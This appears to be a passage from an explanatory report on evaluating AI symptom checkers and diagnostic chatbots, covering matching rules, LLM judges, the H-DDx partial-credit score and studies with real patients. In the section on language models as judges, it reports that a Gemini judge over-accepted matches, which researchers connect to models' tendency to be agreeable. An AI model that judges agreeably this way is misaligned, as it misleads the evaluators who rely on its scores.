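Kong and colleagues don't name particular pairs of diseases in their discussion, and some of the confusion may come from overlapping labels. The most common diagnoses in the hospital's records include "coronary heart disease" and "coronary atherosclerotic heart disease", two names for much the same illness, and unstable angina, which is one form of it. They also include "chest pain" and "chest tightness". The main diagnosis for 28.8% of patients in the test set was a symptom or sign rather than a disease. If a patient went home with the diagnosis "chest pain" and the model answered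 "angina", the model may have been wrong, or it may have identified a cause that the hospital didn't record.

The scoring also favoured short lists. All but 36 of the 1,088 patients had a single recorded diagnosis, so each extra disease on a list usually lowered its precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly twice the top-1 accuracy of Lingshu-7B, but its precision was 11.4% against Lingshu-7B's 32.0%, and it scored well below Lingshu-7B on Kong and colleagues' combined score.

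### Diseases that are not on the list

Symptom2Disease and the GPT-4o chatbot's list both include reflux but not heart attack, the most dangerous condition to confuse with reflux. CLIN-LLM and the chatbot both identified every case of reflux, but their tests could not include that confusion. If someone having a heart attack described a burning pain in the chest to CLIN-LLM, it would have to choose from 24 diseases, and reflux would be a likely choice. Its check for doubtful cases might catch the error, but none of the 240 test descriptions came from someone having a heart attack.

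Diseases outside the list limit the accuracy a program can reach, as do the vignettes that Ubie's test left out. If 30% of a website's users have a disease that the program can't suggest, its top-k accuracy can't exceed 70%, however large k is.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues ran into the same limit when they asked a doctor to review CASANDE's work on 20 of the DDXPlus patients. He thought the information it gathered would help a doctor list possible diseases. But he could not definitively judge CASANDE's own lists, because he would have considered diseases beyond the 49 in DDXPlus.

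Evaluators could test whether a symptom checker recognizes when no listed disease fits by adding patients with unlisted diseases and counting "none of these" as the right answer. If the list includes reflux but not heart attack, some of the added patients should be heart attack cases, because the two conditions can cause similar symptoms.

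## Deciding when a suggested diagnosis counts as correct

Symptom checkers and chatbots usually answer in their own words, unlike a classifier with a fixed list of diseases. When Lim and colleagues asked 22 language models for five diagnoses on each of 730 DDXPlus cases, the models gave 4,905 different names, although the dataset has only 49 diseases. Evaluators therefore need a matching rule to decide which names count as correct.

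Every top-k score depends on the rule for counting a suggested diagnosis as correct, which determines whether confusing two similar diseases is an error. The hypothetical System P lists "viral sore throat" first for all 20 strep patients in a test of 1,000. If only strep counts as correct for these patients, its top-1 accuracy is 90.0%. If any throat infection counts, the 20 errors become successes and its accuracy rises to 92.0%, the same as that of System Q, which never confuses the two diseases. Under this looser rule, separate scores for each disease wouldn't reveal the errors either, because all 20 patients would be on the diagonal of the confusion matrix and recall for strep would be 100%. Hammoud's audit came close to this kind of rule when it accepted a "directly related disease".

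### Names, codes and doctors

The strictest rule accepts only the same name, so it rejects "myocardial infarction" when the answer key has "heart attack". Comparing diagnosis codes solves this problem because synonyms share a code. The usual codes come from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. But requiring an exact code match can also be too strict. Influenza with respiratory symptoms is J10.1 if a laboratory has identified the virus and J11.1 if it hasn't, and a chatbot can't determine which applies from symptoms alone.

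Someone also has to assign the codes, and language models are bad at doing this from memory. For *MTDiag*, a set of simulated diagnostic conversations, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried using a medical language model to look up standard medical identifiers, but it invented ones that don't exist. They also cite a study in which language models chose the right ICD-10 code only 26% of the time.

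Doctors can recognise synonyms without codes. In Google's SymptomAI study, Breda and colleagues gave a clinician three lists of diagnoses for each conversation, one from the chatbot and two from other clinicians. The clinician marked where the participant's reported diagnosis appeared on each list, accepting only a "clinically identical" disease. This criterion leaves room for judgement. On the rating form, one sample list has "tendonitis" first and another has "achilles tendinitis" fourth. If the participant had reported Achilles tendinitis, a lenient clinician would record a top-1 success for the list with "tendonitis", and a strict one would record a miss.

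Only one clinician decided each match, so the study can't show how often two would have agreed. Breda and colleagues write that the clinicians did not know who had written each list, but their description of the procedure suggests that the clinicians learned which list was the chatbot's before they marked the matches.

Other researchers use the Bond/Graber scale, which grades a whole list by its best suggestion. A list scores 5 if it contains the actual diagnosis and 4 if it contains "something very close, but not exact". Lower scores are for lists whose suggestions are at best loosely related. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used the scale for lists that Google's chatbot AMIE gave to clinic patients. Two doctors scored each list separately, then discussed their disagreements. The study's top-k figures count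 both 4s and 5s as correct.

The scale measures how close a suggestion is to the correct diagnosis, not how much harm the mistake could do. Two doctors could easily agree that stable angina is "very close" to unstable angina, although only unstable angina is an emergency. But the scale gives exact matches and near misses different scores, so researchers can report the number of each, as Brodeur and colleagues do.

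### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of lists by hand is slow, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two diagnoses match. For their top-5 scores, Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of the two diagnoses and asked, "Is our predicted diagnosis correct (y/n)?" The prompt, which they took from earlier work, doesn't define "correct", so the matching rule is left to the model each time.

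Two of their examples show that the judge's strictness can vary. For a 21-year-old woman with an upper respiratory tract infection, the small model Gemma3-4B listed viral meningitis, sinusitis, acute pharyngitis, COVID-19 and a skin infection. The judge accepted acute pharyngitis (a sore throat) as a match. A 62-year-old woman with osteoporosis had broken a rib during fits of coughing, and her reference diagnosis was "spontaneous rib fracture". The judge gave no credit to a list that included "rib fracture". The judge was more lenient in the more doubtful case, since acute pharyngitis is a different diagnosis from the same family, while "rib fracture" is a less specific name for the woman's injury.

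Breda and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly, having Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the chatbot's lists for the 517 participants whose cases clinicians had already rated. With the clinicians' ratings taken as correct, the judge's F1 was 0.918. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the lists contained the right diagnosis, so a judge that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86.

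A more useful figure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a judge that can't tell matches from non-matches and 1 for a perfect one. Gemini's was 0.866, which is good but leaves a fair number of errors. In most of the disagreements, Gemini called the pair a match and the clinician didn't. Breda and colleagues connect this to language models' known tendency to be agreeable. When they reviewed the disagreements, they found some mistakes by clinicians and many cases in which one of the two diagnoses was too vague to tell whether they matched.

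They concluded that the judge was good enough to score all 1,228 participants who had reported a diagnosis. This is reasonable for measuring overall accuracy, though the figure will probably be a little high. It is much less reassuring for similar diseases, because most comparisons between diagnoses are easy, and a judge can get nearly all of them right while failing on the hard ones. Suppose a judge's only mistake in marking System P's first answers was to accept "viral sore throat" for strep. It would agree with a strict doctor on 980 of the 1,000 patients, or 98%, but miss every case of the confusion that the test was meant to find. An evaluator interested in similar diseases has to check the judge on those pairs separately.

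### The same answers under two rules

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) scores the same answers twice to measure how much the rule for counting a diagnosis as correct matters. Its test is based on the oral examinations that medical students take. A language model starts with a brief description of a patient, asks questions, requests examinations and tests, and gives up to five diagnoses. In a separate run, each model got the whole case at once, including the test results.

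Under the exact rule, the name or ICD-10 code had to match a reference diagnosis. Under the approximate rule, an answer could also count in any of three other ways:

- it had a broader code for the right disease
- it matched another diagnosis that the dataset accepts as plausible for that patient
- its name was similar enough in meaning, according to software that compares texts

These are the percentages for 934 cases when the models had all the information:

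| Model | Exact top-1 | Approximate top-1 | Exact top-3 | Approximate top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 93 | 84 | 98 |
| o4-mini | 63 | 94 | 79 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 93 | 77 | 97 |
| Grok 3 mini | 60 | 92 | 76 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52 | 91 | 70 | 96 |
| Qwen 3 | 47 | 90 | 66 | 96 |

The approximate rule raised top-1 accuracy by 24 to 43 points. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 22 points under the exact rule to four. o4-mini replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader, but its one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

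The effect was even larger when the models had to diagnose before seeing any test results, which is closer to what a symptom checker does. For the same answers, Gemini's top-1 accuracy was 17% under the exact rule and 65% under the approximate one. Under both rules, the model also had to order at least one relevant test for the diagnosis, so the figures measure more than whether it named the right disease.

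Neither rule is clearly better. The exact rule penalises harmless differences in wording and coding. The approximate rule gives full credit for a plausible alternative, often a disease that resembles the correct one. This is fair if the model's input could not have distinguished the two diseases, but hard to defend if the input included test results that did.

Even the exact rule accepts a more specific code than the one in the answer key, but not a less specific one. If the key has "acute pharyngitis" (J02), an answer of "strep throat" (J02.0) counts as exactly right, whether or not the patient has strep.

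### How H-DDx gives partial credit

All these rules give a yes-or-no result. H-DDx, which Lim and colleagues propose, gives partial credit according to how close two diseases are in ICD-10, a classification tree with four levels. Influenza, for example, can have the code J11.1, which belongs to the category J11, the section J09–J18 (influenza and pneumonia) and the chapter J00–J99 (diseases of the respiratory system).

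The method has three steps.

To map each diagnosis to an ICD-10 code, software picks the 15 ICD-10 names closest to it in meaning, and GPT-4o chooses one of them. Choosing from a short list is much easier than recalling a code. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, this method found the right code 93.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for taking the closest name.

The program expands the system's list and the reference list by adding every level above each code, up to the chapter. A level that several diseases share counts only once.

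**Comparing.** The program counts the entries, or nodes, that the two expanded lists have in common:

- hierarchical precision = shared nodes ÷ nodes on the system's expanded list
- hierarchical recall = shared nodes ÷ nodes on the reference expanded list

It averages each of these over all patients, and the final score, called HDF1, is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Suppose that a patient has influenza and each list contains only one disease. The expanded lists look like this:

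- influenza: J11.1, J11, J09–J18, J00–J99
- pneumonia: J18.9, J18, J09–J18, J00–J99
- migraine: G43.9, G43, G40–G47, G00–G99

The answer "pneumonia" shares two of the four nodes, so its precision and recall are both 2/4 and it scores 0.5. The answer "migraine" shares none and scores 0. Under top-1 accuracy, both answers would be wrong.

### What the new score changed

Lim and colleagues compared HDF1 with top-5 accuracy, using the GPT-4o judge for the latter. These are the five models with the highest HDF1, plus Phi-3.5-mini, the general model from which Microsoft made the medical model MediPhi:

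| Model | Top-5 accuracy | HDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 0.367 |
| MediPhi | 66.6% | 0.353 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 0.350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 0.350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.2% | 0.348 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.5% | 0.319 |

MediPhi ranked 20th of the 22 models on top-5 accuracy but second on HDF1. When Lim and colleagues scored each level of the tree separately, MediPhi did well on chapters, sections and categories but was weak on the most specific codes. They conclude that the usual scores undervalue specialised medical models, which find the right area of medicine even when they miss the exact disease.

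Less than 0.005 separates second place from fifth, so the jump is less impressive than it looks. With 730 cases, a different sample could well have reordered those four models. Medical training also didn't help with every type of disease. MediPhi scored much higher than Phi-3.5-mini on blood, digestive and respiratory diseases, but on infectious diseases it scored 8.0 out of 100, compared with 11.5 for Phi-3.5-mini.

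The two scores also differ in more than partial credit. Top-5 accuracy checks only for the disease the patient has. HDF1 compares the system's list with the whole DDXPlus reference list, which a rule-based program generated, and penalises extra diseases. Some of MediPhi's rise may therefore be unrelated to near misses.

One of Lim's examples supports this suspicion. A 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. Her reference list also contained bronchitis, a lung tumour, tuberculosis and fluid in the lungs.

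| | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases listed | bronchiectasis, bleeding in the lungs, COPD, pulmonary embolism, pneumonia | pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis, pulmonary embolism, lung cancer |
| Nodes on expanded list | 16 | 15 |
| Nodes shared with the reference's 13 | 3 | 8 |
| HDF1 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Top-5 accuracy | 1 | 0 |

MediPhi scored 0.57 without listing the right disease, while GPT-4o listed it first and scored 0.21. Lim and colleagues defend this result, arguing that MediPhi's list is a coherent set of possibilities for someone prone to lung infections, while GPT-4o's includes bleeding in the lungs, which is a symptom rather than a disease.

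MediPhi named three of the five diseases on the reference list and GPT-4o named one, so ordinary list F1, which gives no partial credit, would be 0.60 for MediPhi and 0.20 for GPT-4o. The difference between their scores in this example therefore comes mainly from replacing the patient's disease with a reference list, and the tree makes hardly any difference.

The woman's own disease accounts for just one of the 13 reference nodes. If GPT-4o had written "bronchitis" instead of "bronchiectasis", its list would still have shared three nodes with the reference and scored 0.21. HDF1 can be a fair measure of how closely a list resembles the one in the dataset, but it gives almost no information about whether the list includes the patient's disease.

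### Errors in the codes

The mapping step also introduces errors. Two of the mistakes that Lim and colleagues list among the 101 test diagnoses have the wrong parent in ICD-10, although they write that all the mistakes had the right parent and so would matter little. The method assigned "transient fatigue" to heat fatigue, which is in the chapter on injuries and poisoning instead of the one on symptoms. It also put drug-induced acute kidney injury in a different section of the chapter on kidney and urinary diseases. In an appendix, Lim and colleagues claim only that most of the mistakes were close.

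At an error rate of 7%, about 340 of the 4,905 names would have the wrong code. Lim and colleagues use the same table of codes for every model, so the same words always get the same code. They say this removes any bias from the mapping, but a wrong code still hurts the models that use those words most often.

The reference codes can also be wrong. In another example, a patient with lupus is coded M34, which ICD-10 uses for systemic sclerosis. Lupus is M32, so a correct answer of lupus would probably be coded M32 and lose part of its credit.

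H-DDx is, however, more transparent than a yes-or-no judge, because anyone with the codes can recalculate the score for the woman with bronchiectasis and see how it was reached.

### Neighbours in ICD-10 are not always look-alikes

ICD-10 groups diseases mostly by cause or by the part of the body they affect, not by the symptoms they cause. The table below applies the H-DDx calculation to a list containing one disease, as in the influenza example.

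| Patient has | System names | Credit | Likely cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable angina (I20.0) | Stable angina (I20.8) | 0.75 | An emergency goes untreated |
| Strep throat (J02.0) | Viral sore throat (J02.8) | 0.75 | No antibiotics |
| Common cold (J00) | Viral sore throat (J02.8) | 0.57 | Almost none |
| Influenza (J11.1) | Pneumonia (J18.9) | 0.50 | Antibiotics instead of an antiviral |
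| Influenza (J11.1) | COVID-19 (U07.1) | 0 | The wrong antiviral |
| Pulmonary embolism (I26.9) | Pneumonia (J18.9) | 0 | A clot in the lung goes untreated |
| Heart attack (I21.9) | Acid reflux (K21.9) | 0 | A heart attack goes untreated |

Two clinically important mistakes receive the most credit, while a harmless one receives less. For example, strep throat and a viral sore throat are in the same category because both are inflammations of the throat, but only strep needs antibiotics.

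In the table, diseases with similar symptoms score 0 if they are in different chapters. Pneumonia and pulmonary embolism can both cause breathlessness, a cough and chest pain that gets worse with breathing, but one is in the respiratory chapter and the other in the circulatory chapter. COVID-19 is in a chapter of codes for special purposes, so by this measure it is as far from influenza as migraine is. A score of 0 for missing a pulmonary embolism is reasonable, since the mistake is dangerous. But the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the system misinterpreted the symptoms or picked the wrong one of two similar diseases.

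Lim and colleagues cite a diagnosis of viral upper respiratory infection in a patient with influenza as an example of a minor error. But under their scoring method, that diagnosis (J06.9) scores 0.25 because it shares only the ICD-10 chapter with influenza, while pneumonia scores 0.5.

The credit is also the same whichever way the mistake goes. Mistaking unstable angina for stable angina scores 0.75, as does the reverse, although the first mistake is far more dangerous. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that ICD-10 may miss clinical nuances and plan to try SNOMED CT, a more detailed medical vocabulary. More detail would help with some pairs, but a classification based on causes and organs will still put strep next to other sore throats.

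### When partial credit is right

Partial credit makes sense when the mistake would not change the patient's treatment or how urgently they need it. A system deserves nearly full credit if it suggests a viral sore throat for someone with a cold, influenza under the wrong influenza code, or a rib fracture when the correct diagnosis is spontaneous rib fracture.

If the suggested disease differs from the correct one in treatment or urgency, partial credit can hide the error that matters most. Calling strep throat viral or unstable angina stable should count as wrong, however close the diagnostic codes are. An evaluator can record separately that the system suggested a related disease.

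Applying this rule takes clinical judgement. The 266 diseases in Hammoud's vignettes could form more than 35,000 pairs, which is too many to review, but doctors only need to review the pairs where a system's answer differs from the reference. They can publish their decisions so that others can challenge them. An LLM judge could apply the same rule if it were asked about treatment and urgency instead of whether the diagnosis is "correct", but someone would still have to check its decisions against those of doctors on similar diseases.

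Chouayfati and colleagues propose a similar approach for MTDiag, which scores closeness and harm separately. It measures closeness by the distance between ICD-10 codes. In their example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis (M31.6), an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness in both eyes. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision, and finds the disease. Another asks about stress, screen time and drinking enough water, and diagnoses a tension headache (G44.2). The two codes are in different chapters, so the distance is large, but naming a heart attack without specifying the type would be a small error.

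Chouayfati and colleagues' separate harm index has three levels: recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's real disease, delaying care, and leaving out critical advice. The tension headache falls under delayed care. The distance and the harm index agree here, but they wouldn't for unstable angina, because the distance between the two kinds of angina is small and only the harm index could show how serious the mistake is. They propose the distance in words, without a formula, and have not yet scored any models with it.

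They also suggest treating an answer as "clinically consistent" if it matches one of the patient's secondary diagnoses, the other conditions in their record. This is sensible when a patient has two minor illnesses and either could explain the symptoms. But if a patient with a long history of reflux comes in with a heart attack and the system answers "reflux", the answer matches a secondary diagnosis and looks like a near miss. The harm index would still show the mistake, as long as the evaluator reports the index and the distance as separate scores.

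## Studies with real users and patients

Testers who enter vignettes know what a good description of an illness contains, and artificial patients will answer any number of questions. Real users may leave out an important symptom, give up after two messages, or ignore a correct answer. Their cases also have no predetermined diagnosis to score the results against.

### How a correct answer gets lost

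Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked them to respond as if they had the illness. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

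When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of their answers. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of theirs.

Neither figure is a top-k score, although Breda and colleagues describe the difference between them as a fall in "top-3 accuracy". Four doctors wrote differential diagnoses for each scenario, and Bean and colleagues pooled these diagnoses into one list. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on that list, in any position. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so most answers had no third condition to score.

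The pooled list also makes it easier for a similar disease to count as correct. For the student's headache, the list includes subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), meningitis and cluster headache. A participant who wrote only "cluster headache", which is very painful but not life-threatening, would have been marked correct. Bean and colleagues partly compensated by also comparing the answers with a list of more serious "red flag" conditions.

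The share of answers with a relevant condition fell in two stages:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came from what participants told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, although the participants had the full scenario in front of them. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to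 lie down in a dark room.

The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then wrote down, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones. This is direct evidence against relying on top-k accuracy for tools people use at home, because a correct entry further down the list helps only if the reader can recognise it.

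The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a chatbot, which implies that the control group succeeded about 45% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, and each group chose it less than half the time.

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. The much cheaper simulated conversations therefore could not have predicted these results.

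### SymptomAI and its 13,917 users

The people who used Google's SymptomAI had symptoms of their own, unlike Bean's participants, who were acting. About 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. Only 1,228 of those 13,917 (9%) also reported a usable diagnosis from a health professional.

Breda and colleagues assigned participants at random to five versions of the chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

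- a basic version, in which the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot
- a fixed set of questions that doctors learn to ask, about matters such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse
- the same topics, with freedom to skip irrelevant questions
- questions of the chatbot's own choosing, with an updated list of diagnoses at every turn
- questions of its own choosing, with a list only at the end

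All four versions that questioned the user had a significantly higher top-5 accuracy than the basic one. The two that followed the doctors' questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, and the two that chose their own had 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Breda and colleagues put the average gain from questioning at 27.57%, but don't specify whether this is a relative increase (which would put the basic version's accuracy at roughly 59%) or a difference in percentage points (roughly 47%). The gain is large either way, and it is more convincing than the link between questions and accuracy in Ceney's audit because Breda's study assigned users to versions at random.

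The comparison with clinicians covers the 517 conversations for which two family doctors each wrote a list of possible diagnoses, using transcripts with the chatbot's suggestions removed. Another family doctor ranked the three lists before marking any matches, without knowing who had written them. This doctor ranked the chatbot's list first in just over half of the cases, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

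The chatbot's lists also contained the participant's reported diagnosis more often, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This ratio is based only on cases in which exactly one of the two lists contained the diagnosis, and in about 72% of those it was the chatbot's list.

The clinicians could not ask their own questions, examine the patient or see medical records, so this result does not show that the chatbot would beat a doctor who was seeing the patient. The chatbot's advantage also depended on how much the conversation revealed. The two did about equally well when the clinicians were confident in their lists, and the chatbot did better when the clinicians were unsure.

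One explanation Breda and colleagues consider is that the model has learned which illnesses are most common for a given set of symptoms. A system that ranks illnesses by frequency will do well on vague cases, as System P did with sore throats. Breda and colleagues think the model does more than this, since it also handled conversations with irrelevant symptoms or several conditions at once. Counting which diseases the chatbot named in place of the right one could settle the question, but overall accuracy can't.

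### Two populations and 50 vignettes

Breda and colleagues used the LLM judge they had checked against the clinicians to score everyone who had reported a diagnosis. They also scored 1,509 members of a US survey panel who had recently been ill and received a diagnosis. The main text gives a top-5 accuracy of 77.7% for the Fitbit users and 72.6% for the panel, but two appendix tables reverse these figures. The tables are almost certainly right, because their results for separate illness groups add up to 892 hits among the 1,228 Fitbit users (72.6%) and 1,173 among the 1,509 panel members (77.7%).

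The order matters because the panel had an easier task. Its members answered a long structured survey and described an illness whose name they already knew. Someone told they had a kidney stone may remember the pain in their side better than the tiredness. Some of the Fitbit users had also already been diagnosed, but others saw a professional only in the two weeks after the conversation.

The same paper reports that the underlying Gemini model reached a top-5 accuracy of 91.5% on 50 vignettes written for testing symptom checkers. The model received each vignette as a finished text averaging 78 words. The Fitbit conversations averaged 748 words, and top-5 accuracy on them was 19 points lower. Differences in the questions people answered, the mix of diseases and the quality of the reference diagnoses probably all contributed, so users describing their symptoms badly can't explain the whole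 gap.

A better model might not close the gap. Breda and colleagues gave the finished transcripts to newer Gemini models, and accuracy rose only slightly. This test couldn't measure whether the newer models would have asked better questions if they had conducted the interviews.

Even the 72.6% figure leaves out some failures, because Breda and colleagues dropped conversations in which the user typed fewer than ten words in total and those that Gemini rated impossible to assess. Users who type too little also get poor answers.

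Top-1 accuracy was much lower than top-5 accuracy, and both varied between illness groups. These are some of the results for the Fitbit users:

| Illness group | Cases | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones, metabolism and kidneys | 75 | 29.3% | 60.0% |
| Digestive | 87 | 35.6% | 60.9% |
| Heart and circulation | 105 | 38.1% | 69.5% |
| Respiratory | 153 | 44.4% | 71.2% |
| Mental health | 77 | 53.2% | 89.6% |
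| Urinary and reproductive | 57 | 57.9% | 86.0% |
| All groups | 1,228 | 43.2% | 72.6% |

Of the 105 people with a heart or circulation problem, 40 saw the right diagnosis at the top of the list, 33 saw it in second to fifth place, and 32 did not see it at all. The paper does not report which diagnoses came first for the other 65 people.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran a smaller but more careful test of AMIE, another Google chatbot. They recruited patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before the visit, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat while a doctor watched over a video call, ready to step in. AMIE asked questions and then offered a list of possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98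 attended the visit and were included in the results.

The reference diagnosis was better than a participant's own report. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's lists read each patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on the most reasonable diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy rose with each of the first seven places on the list and then stopped:

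| Places counted | Patients with a match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56.1% |
| 2 | 68 | 69.4% |
| 3 | 73 | 74.5% |
| 5 | 83 | 84.7% |
| 7 | 88 | 89.8% |

Of these 88 matches, 80 were exact and eight were only "very close" to the diagnosis, a 4 on the Bond/Graber scale. If only exact matches count, the diagnosis was on the list for 81.6% of patients instead of 89.8%. Brodeur and colleagues do not report where the eight close matches ranked. Exact top-1 accuracy would be 48% (47 of 98) if all eight were in first place and 56% if none were. The 56% figure has a 95% interval of about 46 to 66% from chance alone. The published scores also don't show whether any of the eight close matches confused two similar diseases that need different treatment.

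Doctors did about as well as AMIE. For each of 98 patients, a panel compared the doctor's list of possible diagnoses with AMIE's, without knowing who had written which and with both lists cut to the same length. The panel rated the lists equally good for 67 patients, preferred the doctor's for 18 and preferred AMIE's for 13. The doctors had the advantage of an examination, the patient's records and, in many cases, AMIE's own summary.

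AMIE also estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Its confidence rose during a chat whether or not it was moving toward the right diagnosis. In the unsuccessful chats, its accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start, and its final uncertainty was no greater than in the successful ones. These probabilities would not have given a patient or doctor a useful warning that the top-ranked diagnosis was wrong.

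The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and the clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack in someone who thought they had heartburn. The doctors watching the chats never had to stop one on safety grounds. The preprint reports that they added to or corrected something three times, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a report on the later journal version, puts the number at up to six.

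*The Lancet* published that version in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The choice of k affected how accuracy on the same 98 lists was reported. The preprint's abstract gives 90% and 75%, whereas Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reported that the chatbot matched the doctors in more than half of cases.

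### When nobody runs the test

A laboratory result, scan or other test confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 of the 98 patients in Boston. The other 52 had presumptive diagnoses, meaning that a doctor judged the diagnosis the best explanation without a confirming test. AMIE tended to be more accurate on the presumptive diagnoses, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, a gap in top-1 accuracy would need to be about 20 percentage points to reach significance.

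Presumptive diagnoses may belong to easier cases. A doctor who is sure that a patient has a cold won't order tests, and a chatbot is likely to be right about the same patient. But AMIE and the doctor may also have made the same guess, which nobody checked. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that many urgent complaints go away without treatment, which leaves the doctor's first impression as the only reference diagnosis. Someone reading the records eight weeks later could find a missed cancer, but couldn't tell whether a sore throat that got better in a week was strep.

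This affects similar diseases most, because doctors need a test to tell them apart. In the earlier hypothetical example of 200 sore throats, 180 viral and 20 strep, suppose the doctors swab nobody and record all 200 as viral. System P, which always puts viral sore throat first, now agrees with the reference diagnosis every time, while System Q, which recognises every case of strep, is marked wrong on all 20.

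| | True top-1 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy against the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| System P | 90% | 100% |
| System Q | 100% | 90% |

The weak reference standard has reversed the order of the two systems. Scoring each disease separately would not reveal the problem, because the records contain no strep patients from which to calculate recall for strep. In practice, doctors swab some patients, so the distortion is smaller, but they tend to swab those whose symptoms already suggest strep. The remaining strep cases, with symptoms that look viral, are the hardest for a symptom checker to find and the most likely to be mislabeled.

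Agreement between a chatbot and a doctor is also weaker evidence when they have the same habits. A language model learns from text that doctors wrote, so it probably shares some of their habits, such as calling an untested cough and fever a viral infection. In Boston, the doctors were not fully independent of the chatbot either, because the clinic sent them AMIE's chat and list before the visit. Doctors returned surveys for 60 visits and had read the material for 44 of them. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The three doctors who later settled the final diagnosis had not seen AMIE's list, but they read notes by colleagues who often had.

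Errors in the reference diagnosis can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. If 12% of the recorded diagnoses were wrong, which is the middle of the range Breda and colleagues cite for clinical encounters, a chatbot that was always right would score only 88% at top-1. SymptomAI's 72.6% may therefore be too low for some illnesses and too high for others, by unknown amounts.

The data leave out people who never see a professional. More than nine in ten SymptomAI users reported no usable diagnosis, and many of them presumably got better on their own. Breda and colleagues found that whether users reported a diagnosis had little to do with their age, sex or type of illness, but the study took the type of illness from the chatbot's first suggestion. If the chatbot had mistaken strep for a viral infection in people who stayed at home, this comparison couldn't have shown the error.

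### Clinics where most patients have similar complaints

Specialist clinics avoid much of this problem because they test nearly everyone. In rheumatology, for example, inflammatory diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and psoriatic arthritis cause painful, stiff joints, and so does osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage wears down. Rheumatologists tell them apart with an examination, blood tests and scans. Early drug treatment can prevent lasting joint damage in the inflammatory diseases.

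Knitza and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport) in rheumatology*, had new patients at German clinics use Ada before a rheumatologist diagnosed them. Of the 164 patients in this interim analysis, 54 turned out to have an inflammatory disease. Ada's results for those 54 depend on how exact the match has to be:

| Ada's suggestions | First suggestion | First five suggestions |
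|---|---|---|
| Any inflammatory rheumatic disease | 23 (43%) | 29 (54%) |
| The patient's own disease | 9 (17%) | 14 (26%) |

Ada's first suggestion was in the right family for 23 patients but was the right disease for only nine. Longer lists barely helped, so unlike in the sore throat example, Ada often failed to find even the right family. It also put an inflammatory disease first for 40 of the 110 patients who didn't have one.

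Ada's 17% is far below the 54% it scored in Hammoud's audit. The two tests differ in many ways, including how similar the cases are. Nearly everyone in a rheumatology clinic has sore joints, while a general vignette set includes many diseases that are easy to tell apart, and even a few of these can raise the average considerably.

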